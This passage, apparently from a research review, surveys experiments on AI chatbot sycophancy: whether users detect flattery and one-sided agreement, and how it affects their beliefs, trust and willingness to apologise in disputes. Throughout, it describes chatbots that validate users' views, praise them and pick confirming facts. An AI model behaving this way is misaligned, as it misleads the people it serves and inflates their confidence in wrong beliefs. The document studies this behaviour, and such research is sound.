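Bo and colleagues also had students rate twelve statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using the chatbot. Students' confidence moved towards the truth with the low-sycophancy chatbot, mainly on statements they had been wrong about, but did not change significantly with the high-sycophancy one. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so they mostly affected how sure the students were.

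### What the students noticed

At the end, an interviewer asked the students to compare the two chatbots.

| What the student described | Number of students |
|---|---|
| One chatbot agreed more, reinforced the student's ideas more or offered fewer alternatives | 7 |
| Some other difference: depth of explanation (3), formatting (1) or tone (1) | 5 |
| No difference | 12 |

The seven students who described something like sycophancy mostly talked about the position the chatbot took and what it left out. One said that it "just said my thoughts are right" and offered no alternatives. Only one of the 24 students named tone as the difference, which is understandable, since the researchers had tried to remove differences in tone.

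Several students noticed a difference but blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the high-sycophancy chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked an open question. These guesses were sensible, because each chatbot was paired with a different program and the students' questions differed too. They were also partly right, since a sycophantic reply does depend on what the user says, but the students saw this as their own fault rather than the chatbot's.

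The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but rated the low-sycophancy one higher for helping them consider alternative ideas. They also felt more engaged when they used it and thought their program had improved more. So at least some of them noticed the effects of sycophancy without identifying the cause, and the reported figure of 71% who did not notice it slightly understates how much the students detected.

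Neither chatbot experience nor knowledge of machine learning predicted who would notice. But with only seven noticers and five predictors, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out even a strong relationship. Sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often. Perhaps their habits protected them whether or not they noticed it.

Seven out of 24 is 29%, but with so small a group, the true rate among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The sessions were also short, with most students asking between two and ten questions. Many who at first reported no difference could name one when the interviewer pressed them, so more might have noticed with more time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed some users for three weeks to see how sycophantic AI affected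 their close relationships. A similarly long study could also ask people about the chatbot's behaviour, to test whether they learn to recognise its agreement or get used to it.

Other features of the experiment could have made the count too high. Asking people to compare two chatbots invites them to come up with differences, and five students came up with differences unrelated to sycophancy. No student used the same chatbot twice, so it is unknown how many would have called one of two identical chatbots more agreeable. Without that false-alarm rate, the students' sensitivity (d′) can't be calculated. The high-sycophancy chatbot was also more extreme than most because it never corrected anyone, and the list of mistakes made the other one unusually likely to correct people. An ordinary chatbot that defers only sometimes should be harder to detect.

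### Advice about people's own quarrels

The final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides more evidence from people who were the targets of sycophancy. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, one more experiment than the 2025 preprint.

Two of the experiments used the four imagined Reddit disputes. One is the 804-person experiment that varied both the verdict and the tone of the reply. In the other, 801 people read the plain-toned replies, and the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

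In the third experiment, participants were the actual targets of the AI's responses. Each of the 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable in half of the conversations, and as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable in the other half.

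The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, in points on scales of 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

| | Varied tone | Varied source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
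| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophancy also affected what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic advice.

On average, participants gave the adviser's verdict more weight and trusted it more, which suggests they did not recognise that it was simply siding with them. But Cheng and colleagues did not ask them whether the adviser was too agreeable, so some may have noticed and not minded.

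In the experiment that varied the source, participants who thought the reply came from an AI rated its quality lower and trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it. Their trust in the adviser's integrity was 1.09 points lower, a gap larger than the effect of sycophancy itself. Yet the sycophantic reply shifted both groups' view of the dispute about equally, so general wariness of AI apparently did not protect them.

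The live chat provides limited evidence about detection because of the instructions given to the model. One version always took the participant's side and the other always opposed it, and neither tried to work out who was right. Some participants must have been in the right. For them, the critical model was the misleading one, so trusting it less was good judgment. The imagined disputes partly avoid this problem because Reddit users had agreed on who was to blame.

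### A friendlier version of the same advice

The experiment that varied tone is the most relevant to whether people use tone as a warning that an AI is being sycophantic to them. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite its favourable replies to reach the opposite verdict, keeping its usual style but using the arguments of the Reddit user who had blamed the person. The model then reworded both versions in a close friend's tone without changing their content.

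The friendly tone made no difference to how much people felt they were in the right. It also had no significant effect on their willingness to make amends, or on their ratings of the reply's quality, the adviser's ability and their likelihood of using the adviser again. The researchers conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to remedy sycophancy.

There was one exception. In the friendly tone, the sycophantic reply's advantage in trust in the adviser's integrity was 0.57 points smaller, which would nearly eliminate the 0.61-point advantage in the table. People may have begun to doubt the sincerity of a reply that both took their side and sounded like a friend, but they still accepted its verdict. The evidence for this exception is weak, because the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 1.14 points to zero.

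### Did people find the sycophantic AI objective?

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reported that participants called the sycophantic AI objective as often as the non-sycophantic one, which "suggests that users could not distinguish when an AI was acting overly agreeable". Taken at face value, this would be the best evidence that people fail to notice when an AI is being sycophantic to them.

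The evidence behind it is much weaker. After the exchange, participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI, and Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to count how many described it as objective, unbiased or neutral. The share was 7% in the sycophantic condition and 8% in the other. More than nine in ten participants in each group did not mention whether the AI was objective, so their views on this are unknown. The researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory.

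Some people spontaneously praised a model for its fairness when it had instructions to take their side. That mistake seems to matter because, in the experiment that varied the source, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly influenced by its sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence from three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. Participants gave their opinion on a divisive subject such as gun control, said how certain they were, and then talked to a chatbot that had instructions to validate their beliefs, instructions to challenge them, or no special instructions (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*).

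People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They were right about the disagreeable chatbots, which had instructions to argue against them, but they missed that the agreeable ones were just as one-sided. Many were apparently judging bias by whether the chatbot shared their opinion. If people looked for sycophancy this way, they would do worse than chance (a negative d′), because they would suspect an honest chatbot that disagreed with them and accept a sycophantic one.

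Similarly, one student in the debugging experiment told the low-sycophancy chatbot that the program could not be overfitting (learning its training data too closely) because the data had only six features. The chatbot correctly replied that the program was overfitting. The student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable, partly because it had insisted on that diagnosis.

Rathje and colleagues also found that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but that their views became more extreme and more certain because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. A reply's tone usually reveals validation but may not reveal a one-sided selection of facts, so a person who learned to discount the validation could still end up with a more extreme opinion.

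### Later evidence on what people prefer

The preference for sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 depends on what people compare it with. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a sycophantic adviser to one that opposed them. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, people preferred an ordinary chatbot to one instructed to be objective, but they did not rate a more sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already sided with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on tests where a neutral model would score 50%, so there may have been little to gain from more sycophancy. Students in Bo and colleagues' study compared a corrective chatbot with a very agreeable one and rated them about equally reliable.

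Naveed and Fain warn against concluding that their participants knowingly preferred wrong answers. The same caution applies to most of this research, because people can approve of a sycophantic chatbot whether or not they notice its sycophancy.

### Why observers seem to do better

In the Toronto study, a randomly chosen observer rating of the flattering chatbot was higher for sycophancy than a randomly chosen rating of the challenging one about nine times out of ten. In Bo and colleagues' study, only seven of 24 students described anything like sycophancy. The gap is striking, but the two groups answered different questions about different chatbots, and there are several possible explanations for it.

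The least interesting explanation is that nobody asked the students directly about sycophancy. The Toronto questionnaire asked people to judge specific statements, such as that the chatbot had not questioned the user's assumptions. Bo and colleagues' interviewer asked only whether the two chatbots had differed. If the students had filled in the Toronto questionnaire for each chatbot, many more of them might have given the sycophantic one a high score for sycophancy.

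Being reminded of sycophancy may help people notice it more than knowing about it does. According to Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the Science paper, users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. When the interviewer raised the subject, twelve of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment described chatbots elsewhere that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. Only four of them were among the seven who had recognised sycophancy in the experiment. The other eight had not recognised it, although they knew what it was and had just spent a quarter of an hour with an extreme case.

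Targets may also have nothing to compare the reply with. Participants in the live chat used only one version of the model, as most chatbot users do. The debugging students used two, but with different programs and different questions. Bo and colleagues also had a machine learning expert compare the chatbots' answers to the same questions, without knowing which chatbot had written which. For 15 sampled questions that contained misconceptions, the expert judged the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating 77% of the time and the other chatbot only 3% of the time. The difference was therefore noticeable in a direct comparison, at least to one person who knew the subject and what to look for. A comparison isn't essential, though, because each of the Toronto observers read only one conversation and still rated it accurately.

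Campbell and Kirmani's sales experiments would suggest that people miss sycophancy because their attention is divided. One student said they had been so absorbed in the problem that the two chatbots seemed the same. But people who read a single reply about an imagined dispute, with no program to fix or conversation to keep up, still trusted it more when it was sycophantic. Distraction may keep people from noticing sycophancy, but it may not be the main reason they trust it.

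Vonk argued that people accept flattery because they want the compliment to be true. The political experiments fit this explanation well, since people have a stake in their opinions and called a chatbot biased when it challenged them. The advice experiments fit it less well. People should have more reason to accept flattery about their own conduct than about a stranger's, but sycophancy raised trust no more in the live chat about real conflicts than in the imagined disputes. The experiments differed in too many ways for this comparison to settle the matter. The students who didn't notice their chatbot's sycophancy also had little reason to be vain about a wine-sorting program, though they may have been attached to their own theories about what was wrong with it.

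The remaining possibility is that the targets faced subtler replies. The Toronto researchers told their chatbot to agree with users and flatter them, whereas Bo and colleagues' chatbot agreed in the manner of an ordinary tutor. In an example Stanford University gives from the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, a user asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. It neither praised the user nor said they were right. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which is why their experiments had no neutral condition.

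A reply can also be sycophantic without containing a false or flattering sentence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in how the facts people see are selected. Suppose someone is trying to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers. The rule is "any rising numbers", but the person believes it is "rising even numbers" and asks a chatbot for examples. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit this belief, such as 8, 10, 12. These also satisfy the true rule, so checking them doesn't reveal the mistake, and the person never sees a sequence that would, such as 3, 7, 20.

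In the mathematical version of the argument, the chatbot draws its examples from the distribution that the person's hypothesis implies, while the person assumes that they come from the true rule. Even a perfectly rational person who makes that assumption will become increasingly confident in a wrong hypothesis. When the researchers tested people on a task of this kind, an ordinary GPT chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. People in that position could be attentive, modest and on the lookout for flattery and still find nothing suspicious in the tone of an example such as 8, 10, 12.

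## How do praise and agreement together affect trust?

A chatbot that flatters people usually agrees with them too, and most experiments have kept the two together, so either could explain a change in trust. Sun and Wang varied them separately, so their chatbot could compliment people without taking their side, or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues had also varied verdict and style separately, but in single replies to imagined disputes, whereas Sun and Wang's participants held a conversation in which the chatbot could change its position.

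### Four versions of one chatbot

Each of the 224 participants, all in the United States, discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Sun and Wang chose the subject because opinion on it was evenly divided. In a preliminary survey of 101 people, 45% viewed self-driving cars positively and 40% negatively.

All four versions used the same background information and had instructions to begin with a balanced overview, then ask what the participant thought. The adapting versions then argued for the participant's view, so a supporter was supposed to hear only about benefits and a sceptic only about risks. The balanced versions kept presenting both sides.

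The complimentary versions had instructions to be warm and praise the user with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" The neutral versions had to avoid emotion, praise and validation, and write in a concise, professional style. In a sample conversation, the complimentary adapting chatbot calls a participant's wish to keep drivers in charge "such a brilliant perspective". The neutral adapting chatbot tells an enthusiast that the available data support their observation, then lists more benefits.

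The chats lasted just under six minutes on average. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed by responding to three statements: that its responses felt artificial, that its messages seemed insincere, and that it was pretending just to please its users. Sun and Wang reversed the scores, so a higher number on the seven-point scale means the chatbot seemed more authentic.

| Tone | Adapting | Balanced | Effect of adapting |
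|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

Adapting to the user made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. The effect of adapting depended on tone, which statisticians call an interaction. If there were no interaction, a difference at least this large between the two effects (0.86 points) would turn up about 3% of the time (p = .033). Averaged across the two tones, adapting made almost no difference, so the interaction would not have been visible without separating the results by tone.

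The neutral chatbot that agreed with people had the highest score of the four. It resembles the plain "Yes" about the stew, where the phrasing gives no sign that the answer depends on what the cook hoped to hear.

However, the top-scoring chatbot was only 0.06 points above the complimentary balanced one, and all four averages were within half a point of the middle of the scale. Sun and Wang describe the 0.48-point drop for the complimentary chatbot as significant, but it is about 1.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), below the usual threshold of about 2. The rise for the neutral chatbot is about 1.3 times its standard error. The evidence that tone changes the effect of adapting is therefore stronger than the evidence for either the drop or the rise alone.

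### Why compliments might backfire

Sun and Wang argue that praise and a convenient change of position are together enough to trigger people's persuasion knowledge. This explains why the chatbot that did both scored lowest, but not why the chatbot that did neither came second lowest, at 3.71. A neutral chatbot that presents both sides gives people no friendly signals to add up, so it should have seemed at least as authentic as the others.

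One possible reason is that the three statements cover two different complaints. People may call flattery insincere and a stiff, impersonal list of pros and cons artificial. Both complaints lower the authenticity score, but only the first relates to sycophancy. Sun and Wang acknowledge that their neutral chatbot was also more formal, so the results could depend on formality as well as on the absence of praise. Separate results for the three statements would help show whether people suspected the complimentary adapting chatbot of trying to please them.

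The complimentary instructions also included some agreement. Their suggested phrases included "You're absolutely right!", which the balanced chatbot was also supposed to use. In a sample conversation, the balanced chatbot tells a sceptic that they are absolutely right about the value of human judgment, then describes systems that combine human judgment with AI. Some participants may have seen this as tactful disagreement. The experiment therefore compares consistent one-sidedness with balance more cleanly than it compares agreement with disagreement.

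### From authenticity to trust

Sun and Wang measured three kinds of trust: whether people thought the chatbot was reliable and well informed (cognitive trust), whether they felt an emotional bond with it (affective trust), and whether they intended to keep using it. They then estimated how much people's other reactions explained any effect on trust.

One of these reactions was reactance, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel pushed. The adapting chatbots provoked less of it than the balanced ones (2.09 vs. 2.75). Another was social presence, the sense of dealing with someone, which was stronger with the complimentary chatbots (4.10 vs. 3.56). The table shows the estimated effect of each path on trust.

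| Path | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting, through less reactance | +0.25 | −0.01 | +0.15 |
| Compliments, through social presence | +0.16 | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| Adapting, through authenticity: effect with compliments minus effect without | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.12 |

The last row is a difference between two effects. The four authenticity scores imply that adapting lowered cognitive trust in the complimentary chatbot by about 0.09 points and raised it in the neutral one by about 0.07. Both effects are small compared with the 0.25 points that adapting added by irritating people less.

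Sun and Wang conclude that adapting reduced trust in the complimentary chatbot. But their figures show a loss only along the path through authenticity, and they don't report average trust in each of the four groups. The estimates come from separate analyses, so they can't just be added up, but they don't rule out that people trusted the complimentary, adapting chatbot at least as much as the complimentary, balanced one. Participants also rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so those who already trusted the chatbot may have rated it as more authentic for that reason.

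The policy discussions that Naveed and Fain ran also count against a large loss of trust from combining praise and agreement. Trust in their two warm, sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from trust in the ordinary version, which was itself fairly sycophantic. The two experiments agree better about the opposite combination. Naveed and Fain's objective version gave little praise and didn't defer, and people trusted it less than the ordinary one. Sun and Wang's neutral balanced chatbot scored poorly for authenticity. People may not see a chatbot as especially honest just because it does nothing to please them.

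### Did people notice the praise and the adapting?

Sun and Wang also asked participants to rate the chatbot on qualities such as being warm, complimentary and polite, and on how much it seemed to adjust its opinions to match theirs. Researchers use such questions to check that participants noticed the difference between versions, but these ratings are also the closest the study comes to testing whether users can detect sycophancy.

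| Rating (1 to 7) | Versions with the behaviour | Versions without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 4.97 | 4.81 | 0.16 |
| Adapting to the user | 4.58 | 4.01 | 0.57 |

These differences are surprisingly small, given that Sun and Wang wrote the instructions to make the contrast as large as possible. One version was meant to praise people throughout and another never to praise them, yet participants rated their tone only 0.16 points apart. The reported p-value (.012) doesn't fit that gap, which is only about as large as its standard error, so one of the figures may be a misprint. In a trial run with 98 other people, the gap was 0.70 points.

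Whichever figures are right, ratings of chatbots with and without the behaviour overlapped a great deal. For both tone and adapting, a random rating of a chatbot with the behaviour would be higher than a random rating of one without it roughly 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the Toronto studies, where observers read someone else's chat, the figure for obsequiousness was 81% to 90%.

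Part of the reason may be that each participant encountered only one version. Without a gushing chatbot for comparison, people may find a businesslike one polite and affirming, and the neutral versions scored well above the middle of the scale. The 0.57-point difference for adapting is more encouraging because it suggests that people had some sense of the chatbot shifting towards their views. But people can notice that a chatbot agrees with them without thinking that anything is wrong.

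Participants' written comments show how that happens. One man who had talked to the neutral adapting chatbot saw that it was agreeing with him but did not attribute this to its programming. "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars," he wrote. Another thought it was fine for an AI to adjust if the user's arguments were valid. Both had noticed the behaviour and found an innocent explanation, much as students in Bo and colleagues' study blamed their own questions when a sycophantic chatbot was unhelpful.

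The complimentary, adapting chatbot drew much more suspicion. Twenty-six people expressed scepticism about it, nearly half the group if the four groups were about equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. These comments came from an open question asking for participants' thoughts, and they are the best evidence in the experiment that ordinary users can recognise sycophancy directed at them.

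Even so, some comments went beyond tone. Ten people complained that the chatbot agreed without adding much, and others worried that constant agreement would keep users from thinking critically. Praise may have made them look harder at the substance of the replies. The questionnaire could also have prompted these criticisms, because it asked whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please its users and whether it had adjusted its opinions. We can't calculate the group's sensitivity (d′) from the 26 sceptics without also knowing how many people wrongly suspected the balanced chatbots of pandering.

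In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but that a chatbot which adapts in a neutral tone is much harder to detect. The comments support this more than the ratings do, because Sun and Wang combined both tones when reporting how much people noticed the adapting. If a neutral chatbot seemed authentic, people may have missed that it was adapting, or they may have noticed and approved.

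### How much weight the result can bear

The interaction had a small effect on authenticity, explaining about 2% of the variation that the other factors did not (a partial eta squared of .02). Sun and Wang had calculated that they needed at least 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 224 people, they would detect an effect this small only a little more than half the time, and they would have needed nearly 400 for an 80% chance. Researchers need to repeat the experiment, because small effects that only just reach significance often shrink or disappear in later studies.

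The experiment also needs repeating on another subject. Few people feel strongly about self-driving cars, and Sun and Wang suggest that a divisive political question might produce different results. More importantly, the subject of self-driving cars has no agreed right answer. Presenting both sides of it is sensible, but presenting both sides of whether boiling makes an old stew safe would be dangerous. The experiment can show which chatbot people found authentic, but it didn't measure how often each version was correct, so it can't show whether people's trust was well calibrated.

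### When the chatbot endorses a wrong answer

In an earlier experiment, where the questions had right answers, sycophancy clearly reduced trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants gave an initial answer, checked it with a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and the other half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they had said. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

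Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 (58%) of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

People might have lost trust because the chatbot pandered to them or because it was wrong. To separate these explanations, Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. In the sycophantic group, self-reported trust fell significantly among those who saw the answers (p = .0016) but not among those who didn't (p = .2609). This suggests that seeing the chatbot's errors caused much of the loss of trust. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each half had only about 25 people and Carro did not directly test whether one half lost more trust than the other.

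Sixteen of those who never saw the correct answers followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout. Yet fifteen of the sixteen said that its responses were unreliable or inaccurate, and twelve gave its tendency to agree with them as the reason. So they had recognised the sycophancy without seeing an error. They may have followed the chatbot anyway because the rules didn't allow them to search the web, which left them no better source, and because following a chatbot that agreed with them only meant keeping their own answers.

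These participants may not have needed tone to recognise the sycophancy. A random guess at a month has a one in twelve chance of being right, so it is suspicious when a chatbot confirms that guess and then two more on equally obscure questions. The set-up also gave participants a hint that ordinary users do not get. Many blamed the chatbot's behaviour on the custom version or on the prompt they had been told to enter, and some said they would use a chatbot again if the instructions did not make it consider their beliefs.

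Carro describes the chatbot's agreement as highly exaggerated and accepts that the experiment can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its answers. Carro also excluded 70 people, some because the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and prioritized accuracy, so the remaining participants had encountered unusually consistent sycophancy.

Visible errors therefore probably explain part of the lost trust, and blatant agreement may explain some of the rest. The experiment gives no evidence that tone contributed. Sun and Wang also found that people can become suspicious even when no answer is provably wrong, but mainly when the chatbot praises them as well as agreeing with them. A chatbot that endorsed one mistaken belief in a neutral tone, with no correction afterwards, would avoid both the visible error and the praise.

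### Agreement, balance and opposition

Whether agreement increases trust also depends on the alternative. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) varied only the stance of a chatbot that prepared people for a discussion with others. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the person's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. People trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than either of the others, and they trusted the balanced one at least as much as the one that agreed.

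Cheng and colleagues compared their sycophantic adviser only with an opposing one, so part of the difference in trust may have come from opposition lowering it. If so, a developer could make a chatbot less one-sided without losing users' trust, as long as it presents other views without constantly arguing against the user.

Two of the people who talked to the opposing chatbot also said that it sometimes changed its opinion, which made it seem less reliable. Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot also changed its position, moving from a balanced view to the user's side, but it seemed more authentic than its balanced counterpart. People may be quicker to object to a change of position when they don't like the new position.

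Trust matters mostly because of how people act on it, and the results on that are less alarming. Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars. Among people who began with a positive or negative view, 72.9% of those who used the neutral adapting chatbot kept or strengthened that view, compared with 67.9% for the complimentary adapting chatbot and about 59% for the two balanced ones. The gap between the two adapting chatbots is only two or three people.

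*Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI-assisted choices. Yu and Rau group it with research that treats sycophancy as a binary or task-specific failure instead of a matter of degree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covered 30 kinds of decision with 1,500 participants. Its ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's initial leaning, yet talking to the chatbot made people's choices less polarised on average. A chatbot can favour someone's side and still mention a consideration they had overlooked, so one-sided help may sometimes be better than no help.

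## Does suspicion of flattery reduce trust in accurate answers?

Flattery can make people trust a chatbot less, which is an improvement only if they trusted it too much before. For example, a cook who asks a chatbot about a stew and dismisses its warm, honest reply as flattery misses good advice because of its tone.

### Too much trust and too little

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on why people rely too much or too little on automated systems. They call the match between a person's trust and the system's actual abilities calibration. People who overtrust a system may rely on it where it fails, while people who undertrust it (Lee and See say "distrust") may reject useful help. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, give the example of drivers who keep control of a car even though its automation could drive more efficiently and safely.

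People can also trust a chatbot too little when it doesn't flatter them. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the objective version of a chatbot less than the ordinary one, although the objective version was the most accurate in tests.

In a set of 100 replies with the same proportions as the earlier invented ones, 70 are accurate and 30 are sycophantic and wrong. Twenty-eight of the accurate replies and 21 of the wrong ones are effusive, so 57% of the effusive replies are accurate (28 of 49), compared with 82% of the plain ones (42 of 51). A user who could judge only by tone would be well calibrated if they felt 57% sure of an effusive reply and 82% sure of a plain one. A user who has learned to treat effusiveness as a warning, and feels only 20% sure of an effusive reply, is right to trust it less than a plain one but trusts it too little.

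If 70% of replies were accurate, a user who felt 70% sure of every reply would be right on average but would trust good and bad replies equally. That user's trust would lack what Lee and See call resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suspicion that lowers trust in all replies equally can correct overconfidence, but it can't improve resolution, just as a change in response bias doesn't change d′.

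### Doubting the flatterer and doubting the statement

Earlier experiments in which flattery lowered trust usually measured trust in the flatterer. Yu and Rau's readers trusted an AI less once its support became lavish, and the Toronto observers trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious. Neither group had to judge whether a particular statement was true, and someone can find a chatbot obsequious and still believe its answer to a factual question, such as the boiling point of water.

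How far doubt about a source should reduce belief in its statements depends on what else the person knows. In probability theory,

odds after the reply = odds before the reply × L

where L is how many times likelier the chatbot is to endorse a statement if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a user thinks L is 3. If they were undecided about the statement (50%), the chatbot's endorsement should make them 75% sure. If flattery makes them suspicious and they lower L to 1.5, they should end up only 60% sure. A user who was already 90% sure would end up at 96% without the suspicion and 93% with it, which is hardly a difference.

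Misplaced suspicion therefore does the most harm to people who rely most on tone because they have little else to judge an answer by.

### A compliment after the sale

The marketing researchers Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke tested whether shoppers distrust a salesperson who flatters them after they have already paid. *Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006) describes the experiment, in which 102 students bought sunglasses at a kiosk in the University of British Columbia's student union. The clerks told one group before they paid that the sunglasses were great and really suited them, told a second group the same thing after they paid, and chatted with a third group without flattering them. The students then reported whether and when the clerk had flattered them, and how trustworthy they found the clerk.

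Students distrusted a flattering sales clerk even when the compliment came too late to affect the sale. The researchers call this the sinister attribution error, in which people suspect a bad motive when the situation gives them little reason to.

The work grew out of Main's doctoral research. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main (2005) first asked people to imagine being flattered in a shop. They reacted reasonably to flattery before a purchase but too negatively to flattery after it. Real shoppers paid even less attention to the timing and responded mostly to whether the clerk had flattered them at all. In another field experiment, the clerk gave a negative evaluation before the compliment, which might have made the clerk seem more candid, but shoppers responded only slightly better.

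Calling the shoppers' reaction an error may be too strong, because a clerk might flatter someone after a sale to discourage a return or to bring the customer back. The clerks were also following a script, so shoppers who doubted their sincerity were right, even if they were wrong about the motive. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had only about 34 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference between flattery before and after the purchase.

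The result is compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that busy customers were fairly trusting when a salesperson's motive was less obvious. Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with observers, while Main and her colleagues compared flattered customers with unflattered ones. A flattered customer can be less suspicious than an observer but more suspicious than a customer who received no compliment.

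People might likewise distrust a chatbot's compliment, even though the chatbot has nothing to sell. But shoppers are unusually wary. Chan mentions a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, compared with 33% for car mechanics. By contrast, some students in the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues trusted chatbots, and one said that a chatbot should correct them if they were wrong.

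The kiosk questionnaire was also about the clerk, not the clerk's statements, so it doesn't show whether shoppers would have believed the clerk if told that the lenses blocked ultraviolet light.

Other research by Darke suggests that doubt can spread from one message to the next. Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, reports that Darke and Robin Ritchie showed people a deceptive advertisement and then measured their response to further advertisements. People responded less favourably to later advertisements from the same source and from other sources they had no good reason to doubt, and still did so 24 hours later. A person who catches one chatbot flattering them might similarly doubt accurate answers from another.

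### Warnings that reduce belief in true claims

Researchers who study misinformation have measured belief in true and false statements separately, which researchers who study flattery rarely do. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues recruited 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong for *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024). Most saw two mock Facebook posts that checked facts, gave tips for judging the news or discussed the problem of misinformation. The rest formed a control group. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

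Hoes and colleagues tested a common version of each kind of post and a version they designed to avoid making people doubt true information. The table shows how far people's accuracy ratings fell below the control group's. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Posts | US: false statements | US: true statements | Poland: false statements | Poland: true statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
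| Fact-check focusing on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check focusing on the claim itself | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News about misinformation, without context | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| News about misinformation, with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

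The new versions did not solve the problem. Tips for spotting biased news reduced belief in accurate news in both countries, although the researchers had hoped the tips would protect it. The tips did not significantly reduce belief in false statements.

In the United States, only the fact-checks improved people's discernment, the difference between their ratings of true and false statements. In Poland, none of the posts improved discernment, and news about misinformation without context made it worse. None of the effects was significant in Hong Kong, and those in the United States had disappeared a week later. So these posts briefly made people more suspicious but usually didn't make them better at telling true statements from false ones.

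Most of the posts did not change people's trust in institutions such as journalists, scientists and the government. People can therefore doubt a true statement and still trust the sources that usually make such statements. An experiment that measured only trust in a chatbot could miss this kind of harm.

Hoes and colleagues argue that most people see far more accurate news than misinformation, so a small drop in belief in accurate news could do more harm than a larger drop in belief in misinformation does good.

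### Learning to spot fakes, or to suspect everything

Over a million people have played *Bad News*, a browser game in which players build a following by spreading misinformation. They learn six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. The game is based on inoculation, the idea that a weak dose of manipulation will help people resist stronger doses later. After playing, people tend to rate false headlines as less reliable.

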